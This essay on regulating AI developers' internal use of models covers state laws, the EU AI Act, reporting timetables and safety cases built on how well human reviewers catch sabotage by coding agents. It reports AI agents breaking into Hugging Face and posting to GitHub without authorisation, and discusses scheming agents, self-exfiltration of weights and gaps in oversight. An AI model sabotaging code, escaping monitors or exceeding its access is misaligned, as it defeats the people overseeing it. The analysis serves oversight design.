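A covered employee can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

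Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the employee accuses an officer or director, that person doesn't receive the report.

The list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a dangerous gap in monitoring has less protection under these provisions than one who tells the attorney general. This matters more now that developers invite evaluators to interview their staff.

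### New York and Illinois

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text on the New York State Senate's website includes the same duties as California's to manage risk from internal use, review safeguards before extensive internal use, and secure unreleased weights. New York's law is somewhat stricter about reporting. A developer that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and it must register with that office.

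Illinois became the third state to adopt this model when its governor signed SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights the law's mandatory outside audit and stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the dates and fines. The table's Illinois entries for summaries, incidents and registration are based on an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the final wording may differ.

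| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but some duties start in 2028 |
| **Summaries of internal-use risk** | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| **Usual deadline for critical incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
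| **Registration** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Special whistleblower rules** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Maximum fine per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Does the EU's AI Act reach a model that never leaves the company?

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is an open question, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. It covers systems that a provider puts into service, including for its "own use", so an internal coding agent seems to qualify. But the provision on scope mentions models only when a provider places them on the market, so a model used only internally may not be covered.

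Under Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

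Two exceptions in the EU AI Act support the view that it doesn't cover internal use. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that the second exception covers an agent that only runs experiments for the next model. Kwon and Casper, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo, argue that the first exception covers only activity before any deployment, including internal deployment, and that the second doesn't extend to developing commercial models. Their reading seems better for an agent that engineers rely on every day, but a company could reasonably disagree.

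The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Code's definition of "use" includes the developer's own use, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including a model that copies its own weights or sabotages the company's work. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

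That last requirement could reveal a great deal about research agents, but Kwon and Casper point out that it is part of a detailed report that a company must submit only when it places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Unless Recital 97 brings such models into scope, the AI Office may learn less about the internal models that contribute most to building their successors than about models on the market.

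### Human oversight and AI literacy

The AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems would suit code reviewers well, but they don't normally apply to research staff who supervise an agent that writes training code. The rules require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the systems' design must help those people stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems are those with listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and those that are safety components of certain products. Writing training code isn't a listed use, though the rules could apply if the company also used the agent to rate its employees' performance. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

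The Act's original rule on AI literacy was broader. It required companies that provide or use AI systems, whatever the level of risk, to take measures to give the staff who work with those systems a sufficient understanding of AI. If the Act covers internal use, this would include research staff. The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have replaced this duty with one requiring the Commission and national governments only to encourage literacy. Neither version includes a test, so a company could offer everyone a general course without finding out whether its reviewers can catch an agent's mistakes.

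### Systems that could escape

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the rules in the EU, California and New York, along with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that the rules don't make clear which internal systems they cover, rely on assessments that can't keep up with systems that change continuously, and give officials no independent way to learn which systems exist. Their analysis suggests that at least one system could fall outside each set of rules.

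| Rules | System that could escape | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | A model that a research group relies on for months in what the company calls testing | The law doesn't define "extensive" internal use, so the company may never carry out the review |
| **New York** | An internal agent that runs entirely in another state | The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
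| **EU** | An agent that gains slightly more training or one new tool each week | The company judges whether a change is material enough to require a new assessment |
| **Federal bill** | A powerful model that the company never releases | The bill's ban applies only to release outside the company, and officials can't request records of a system they don't know about |

The word "extensively" in California's law creates a gap only in the review required before internal use. Whatever the extent of their internal use, developers must manage its risks and send summaries, and they can be fined for misleading the state about catastrophic risk.

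The lack of verification is harder to fix. Officials in California and New York receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither law gives them a technical means of checking what a company tells them. The summaries can also become outdated before the next one is due. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February. By March it may be substantially more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, officials hear nothing until the next quarterly summary.

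One proposal is to base legal duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. A threshold based on the computing power a system uses would be easier to verify, but it might not reflect how dangerous the system is. Under either approach, officials may depend on employees to report violations, so the lack of whistleblower rules in New York's law is significant.

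### When would a new report be due?

The guide by Delaney and colleagues for IAPS proposes a more precise timetable, based on three questions.

1. **Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released?** It might be more capable, have weaker safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A small change, such as one extra tool, doesn't count by itself.
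2. **Does the previous safety case still hold?** If the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased, the developer must update the argument within 14 days. A serious flaw requires a comprehensive update, while a partial one requires an update only on what has changed. A significant and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, another report is due even if no single change required one. It can largely repeat the previous report if little has changed.

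Mythos Preview shows the difference this could make. Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, so a report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Under a purely quarterly schedule, a company that had reported on 23 February could have waited until late May to report the model, more than six weeks after the announcement.

A fourteen-day deadline is still far too long for a regulator to stop a fast-moving agent. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after they got back onto the internet. The deadline would be more useful for slower problems and for learning from early warnings. If OpenAI had noticed its long-task model's unauthorised GitHub post by 11 May, for example, regulators could have had a report by 25 May, eight weeks before the public heard about it.

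The timetable also relies on the developer to decide whether its own safety case still holds. The guide covers deliberate harm by people or models, not ordinary coding errors, so a rise in reviewers' workload would probably not prompt a new report unless it also made deliberate harm harder to catch.

### No minimum standard for reviewers

None of these rules specifies what share of faults reviewers must catch, what qualifications they must have, or how independent they must be from the work they approve. A developer could comply with SB 53 even if its reviewers missed half of all serious faults, as long as it had never promised or claimed anything better.

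The state laws count a model's cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if it happened without "meaningful" human oversight, but they don't define "meaningful." If an engineer approved every step without reading it, the developer might argue that the attack had human oversight, even though the engineer could not have prevented it.

Illinois goes furthest, but its requirements for competence and independence apply to the outside auditor. Under the earlier version of SB 315, the auditor must show that it is competent and must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. It isn't clear whether these rules would disqualify a firm such as Accenture, which sells Claude to its own clients. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including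 whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power. A thorough auditor might examine code review as one of those controls, but the bill sets no standard for judging it.

No law passed since September appears to fill this gap. Tam wrote in late November, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, that the bills before Congress had yet to become law and that Connecticut had adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes audits under California's new laws, but they concern children's safety on chatbots. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

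New York may be able to require more reporting without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could ask each developer what share of planted faults its reviewers catch and how many of those reviewers depend on the work they approve. Developers would then have to report these figures, but would not have to meet a particular standard.

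## What would a safety case that covers the staff contain?

If New York asked developers what share of faults their reviewers catch, the figures would mean little by themselves. A rate of 90 per cent may be enough for changes that are easy to undo but far too low for changes to training data. In a safety case, a developer can explain what a given rate means for safety. European air traffic management has had a method for building a case around human performance since 2004.

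### The Human Factors Case

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, calls its method the Human Factors Case. *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (Dusire, Patterson and Drogoul, 2011) describes the method's five stages for a project such as a new display for air traffic controllers.

In the first stage, the team works out what the project will change. This must cover the procedures, the equipment and everyone whose work will be different. The team then roughly estimates what percentage of the human problems will fall under each of six topics: roles and procedures, teamwork and communication, the fit between person and system, the working environment, staffing, and training.

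In the second stage, people who know the work describe specific situations in which the change could help or do harm, either in interviews or in a workshop that lasts two to four days. They trace how each problem would affect someone's performance and, through it, the whole system. They then suggest remedies, score the problem's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, and add the two scores.

In the third stage, a human factors specialist reviews the list and decides what needs further investigation. EUROCONTROL accepts many kinds of evidence, including literature reviews, interviews, questionnaires, field observation, laboratory experiments, simulations and on-site tests. Before a study starts, the team should write down what it expects to find, who will take part and what it will measure. The method depends on how mature the project is, so the evidence for an early design may be little more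 than interviews.

In the fourth stage, the team turns the remedies into testable requirements. For example, "technicians complete a radar diagnosis in ten minutes or less on average" is a better requirement than "easy to use", which is too vague. The team also plans how to show that the person's role suits human abilities and that the person's work supports the system's intended performance.

The fifth stage runs alongside the other four. The safety case manager checks the evidence, retests early assumptions and passes findings to colleagues, such as a safety specialist who must show that the project has dealt with fatigue.

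An AI developer could use most of this method unchanged. Its reviewers might describe a week in which agents triple the number of code changes, leaving ten minutes to review each one. The developer might then require that reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of faults planted in training code at their normal workload. A model upgrade could call for a new safety case, since *Managing HF Issues for ATM Projects* applies the method to existing systems that gain new functions as well as to new systems.

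The scoring would need to change, though, because it ranks a disastrous but very unlikely problem (5 + 1 = 6) below a minor nuisance that happens all the time (2 + 5 = 7). Dusire and colleagues want the team to examine every remedy, whatever its rank, but a busy developer could easily leave the disastrous problem until last. The method is also voluntary. EUROCONTROL's *The Human Factors Case* (2007), the previous edition, states that its contents are not mandatory.

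### An argument for agents that may change training code

Suppose a developer lets agents rewrite the code that prepares its training data, as in the data-filter example. Its safety case could start from the claim that the way staff use and oversee these agents will keep the risk of serious harm acceptable for the next three months. The developer would have to define "serious" and "acceptable" before seeing any results. The system being assessed would include the agents, their permissions and their monitors, as well as the reviewers, the people who answer alerts and the managers who can overrule them.

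Five claims would support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it | An event that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls prevent or detect misuse by insiders** | Vetting records, the number of people at each level of access, and tests in which someone plays a malicious insider | One person can direct an agent to change training code and also approve the result | A new group, such as contractors, gets access |
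| **Overseers can understand the work** | Tests in which they predict what a change will do and look for a hidden flaw in a finished experiment | They can judge the work only from a summary that an agent wrote | Agents take on a new kind of research |
| **Overseers catch faults at a stated rate** | Planted faults at a normal workload, and a count of objections to sound changes | Reviewers and automated checks mostly miss the same faults | A new model, or a rise of more than a quarter in changes per reviewer |
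| **Overseers can stop the work in time** | Unannounced drills, timed from the first alert to the halt | Faulty code reaches a training run before anyone reads the alert | Training jobs start using new code sooner, or alerts wait longer |
| **Overseers' interests don't decide the outcome** | A comparison of decisions by people with and without a stake in the work | People with a deadline stop fewer runs than others who see the same alerts | A reorganisation puts reviewers under the manager responsible for the launch |

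The misuse claim belongs in the same safety case as the others because people and agents can cause harm together. Barrett and colleagues left human malice to a separate safety case for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company. When they compared their argument with insider risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, they found that they had left out agents that influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or get access for an outsider. If a developer writes two cases, each team may assume that the other has covered these possibilities. The developer could still put sensitive details, such as the access counts, in the confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues recommend.

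Showing that people reviewed every change isn't enough to establish the catch rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the amount of code that passes through human review doesn't measure how deeply people read it, how many defects escaped, or whether a reviewer changed any decision. A developer could at least count how often reviewers sent a change back and were right to do so.

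The claim about stopping the agent has to cover its earlier work too, because its past changes stay in place after it is halted. RobotCorp plans to trace everything the agent has contributed since the last trusted version, remove it from every build and check it again. Barrett and colleagues would test this plan by triggering a real alarm. They would record how long the suspension takes, whether the quarantine finds everything it should, and how often the alarm goes off for no reason.

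Such a quarantine depends on good records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 per cent of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did. OpenAI and Anthropic log far more than most of those developers. But a log of an agent's commands may not show which models were later trained on data the agent filtered.

The claim about interests affects how much weight the other evidence deserves, because a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of planted faults may still approve a colleague's urgent change without checking it properly if that colleague will soon review her work. Separation of duties should help, but the safety case would need evidence that it works, such as a record of runs that staff stopped against a project manager's wishes.

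### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

Someone has to read all this and decide whether agents may keep changing the training code. Barrett and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that a good safety case used to be fair evidence that its authors understood the system. It is no longer fair evidence of that if AI drafts the case or the schedule leaves no time to examine it.

They therefore ask for separate evidence that the decision-maker understands the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. The last is easy to forget. A manager could fully understand whether reviewers make it safe for agents to change training code and never ask whether the agents need that access.

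No manager can master every part of a long safety case. Barrett and colleagues allow managers to defer to a specialist on a part if they can explain what it contributes to the argument and why the specialist deserves their trust. They propose testing managers on the rest. In one test, the manager explains the oversight argument to a colleague, who must be able to restate it without more help. In another, an expert describes a scenario in which a control is unreliable, and the manager writes down what would follow before seeing the answer. In a third, an examiner plants an error in the safety case and asks the manager to find it.

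Four people applied the method to RobotCorp over 12 weeks. They began with Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 model couldn't scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. That argument assumed that oversight designed for human employees works equally well on AI. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption because nobody had quantified it, so no measurement could confirm or refute it. They replaced it with the testable claim that RobotCorp's checks stop at least a stated share of planted sabotage, with few enough false alarms for the team to keep working. They assumed a saboteur who codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole review process.

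They also changed the decision. They couldn't make a convincing case for using the agent, so the manager would instead decide whether to keep paying for controls and evidence that might support its use later. The method led them to claim less, which is a good sign, but the exercise tests it only weakly because the same small team invented the company, wrote the case and played the manager.

### A trial of the agent's explanation

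At RobotCorp, two people must review any change that matters for safety. The engineer who gave the agent its task can't be a reviewer, and reviewers first read the change without the agent's explanation. To test whether withholding the explanation helps, Barrett and colleagues propose a trial, not yet run, in which one group of reviewers sees it and another doesn't. The trial would compare the share of faults each group catches and check whether reviewers miss more faults the longer they work.

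Carlucci and colleagues list automation bias in code review among the things that could lead to a loss of control over internal agents. Reading the agent's explanation first might make that bias worse, but the trial could also find that it helps reviewers. In the data-filter example, a note that the agent had "updated an outdated test" would make the relaxed test look deliberate. In other cases an explanation can expose a fault, because the reviewer sees that the code doesn't do what the agent intended. The trial should include faults that an explanation would hide and faults that it would expose, along with some sound changes to measure how often reviewers object without good reason.

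The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of faults without the explanation and 60 per cent with it. Each group would have to review about 360 faulty changes, for example 30 people with 12 each, for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If everyone also reviewed 12 sound changes and spent half an hour on each change, the trial would take 720 hours of engineers' time. It would need more people if some reviewers were much better than others. A large developer could spare this time, and the result would apply to every pull request its agents open.

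Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the explanation doesn't help reviewers notice a well-hidden fault. The agent can still influence reviewers through its pull request description, code comments and tests.

### Numbers, change and surveillance

A catch rate is much less stable than the strength of a steel bar, because it depends on the workload, the faults and the agent. This matters for a safety case like RobotCorp's, whose top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Half of this allowance goes to human malice, a quarter to agents' mistakes, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Barrett and colleagues developed an argument only for scheming, and they concede that they didn't derive the overall target from anything.

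Suppose, for illustration, that a scheming agent would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm through RobotCorp's code if nobody checked it. Checks on the code would then have to stop the harm 99.75 per cent of the time. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would have to catch 1,197 planted faults without a miss. A team of 30 reviewers that sees 15 planted faults a week would take about 80 weeks, but the claim covers only three months. Evidence about staff can therefore support a claim of 90 per cent, but not one as high as 99.75 per cent.

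Staff and models also change faster than anyone can rewrite a safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore tie the claim to a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these is altered, the agent can propose changes but can't merge them until RobotCorp repeats its tests. A case that covers staff should add the number of reviewers and their workload to that list.

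With a new model every month and a two-week test, agents would be unable to merge anything about half the time. The developer could instead keep using the old model for training code until the new one passes. Slow decay is harder to deal with because no single event prompts the developer to reopen the safety case. A running total would help. For example, managers could be allowed to grant only a set number of exceptions before someone reviews them all.

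Employees may reasonably object to being measured. Evidence for the five claims would include how long each person spends on a review, what they miss and whose work they approve. A manager could use this data to rank staff or identify who reported a problem. Using it that way would also damage the evidence, as the missile officers' cheating suggests. Dusire and colleagues warn that people closely involved in developing a system may already find it hard to admit potential problems.

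US airlines record flight data to find unsafe trends, and the FAA promises not to use data from approved programmes to penalise employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for data about its staff. The safety case would use results for whole teams, a training lead would see individual results, and the managers who set pay would see neither. Investigators of insider misuse need individual logs, so a separate team could hold these and record why it opened them. But a team average would do little to protect individuals if, for example, only three people understand the training-data code.

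### How a tidy argument can mislead

Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for a safety case that holds together because its writers left out whatever doesn't fit. They suggest asking whether the writers smoothed away dissenting views, or made the case coherent only by narrowing the system boundary. The second question is awkward for developers that cite human review as a safeguard but don't report how well their reviewers perform.

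Every safety argument also needs some simplifications that are literally false but accurate enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues examined four candidates from Google DeepMind's argument, and none qualified. Three lacked evidence, and they had already replaced the fourth.

They list 18 objections to RobotCorp's own case, most of them unresolved. At such an early stage, an empty list would be less reassuring. They report no pathological coherence in their own work, yet the case still contains a branch based on the DeepMind argument that they call flawed. They admit the inconsistency and plan to remove the branch, but someone who hadn't written the case would be a better judge of it.

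A safety case should treat software-generated evidence with particular care. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did well with behaviour she could see for herself in a test version. The clearest failures concerned things she could know only from automatic reports, such as whether audits had run. For each such report, the safety case should therefore explain what the software detected, what conclusion this supports and who may act on it.

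### When should technical limits carry the argument?

Human review of agents' code probably gives no real assurance when the safety case needs a catch rate that staff could never demonstrate, when harm arrives faster than people can respond, or when nobody can judge the result. Monperrus argues that it gives none in general, which is too strong. In any of these three situations, a developer should restrict what the agent can do and claim little assurance from its reviewers.

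In the RobotCorp example, the company plans to give its robots hard physical limits that no software can override. Suppose these prevent 99 per cent of the harm that bad code would otherwise cause. The invented risk of 1 in 100 then falls to 1 in 10,000, and checks on the code have to stop only 75 per cent of the remaining harm to reach 1 in 40,000. To support that rate, the checks would have to catch 11 planted faults without a miss, instead of the 1,197 needed without the limits. The calculation assumes that the limits and the checks fail independently, and the 99 per cent needs its own evidence. But a physical limit doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does, and engineers can test it thousands of times.

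Training code has no such physical limits, but a developer can restrict the agent in similar ways. It can give the agent a copy of the data and no way to alter the originals, the monitors or the tests that decide whether a change may merge. It can keep the old filter's output to retrain a model if the new filter proves faulty. It can also automatically block any new filter that discards many more documents than the old one, which might have saved the financial reports even if nobody had noticed the relaxed test. These limits could also let the agent interrupt users less often, which would suit many of them. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced developers, and 11 preferred agents to check in only at key milestones.

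The case would still include a claim about staff, because people set the limits and can get them wrong. A misconfigured network let one of OpenAI's models reach the internet in September, and Anthropic's staff wrongly believed that their cybersecurity tests were isolated. But the claim that staff configure the limits correctly is narrower and easier to test, because a colleague can try to get past them.

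Limits do little when an agent stays within its permissions but draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment. If that error could do serious harm and reviewers can't reliably catch it either, the developer has no case for letting agents change that code.
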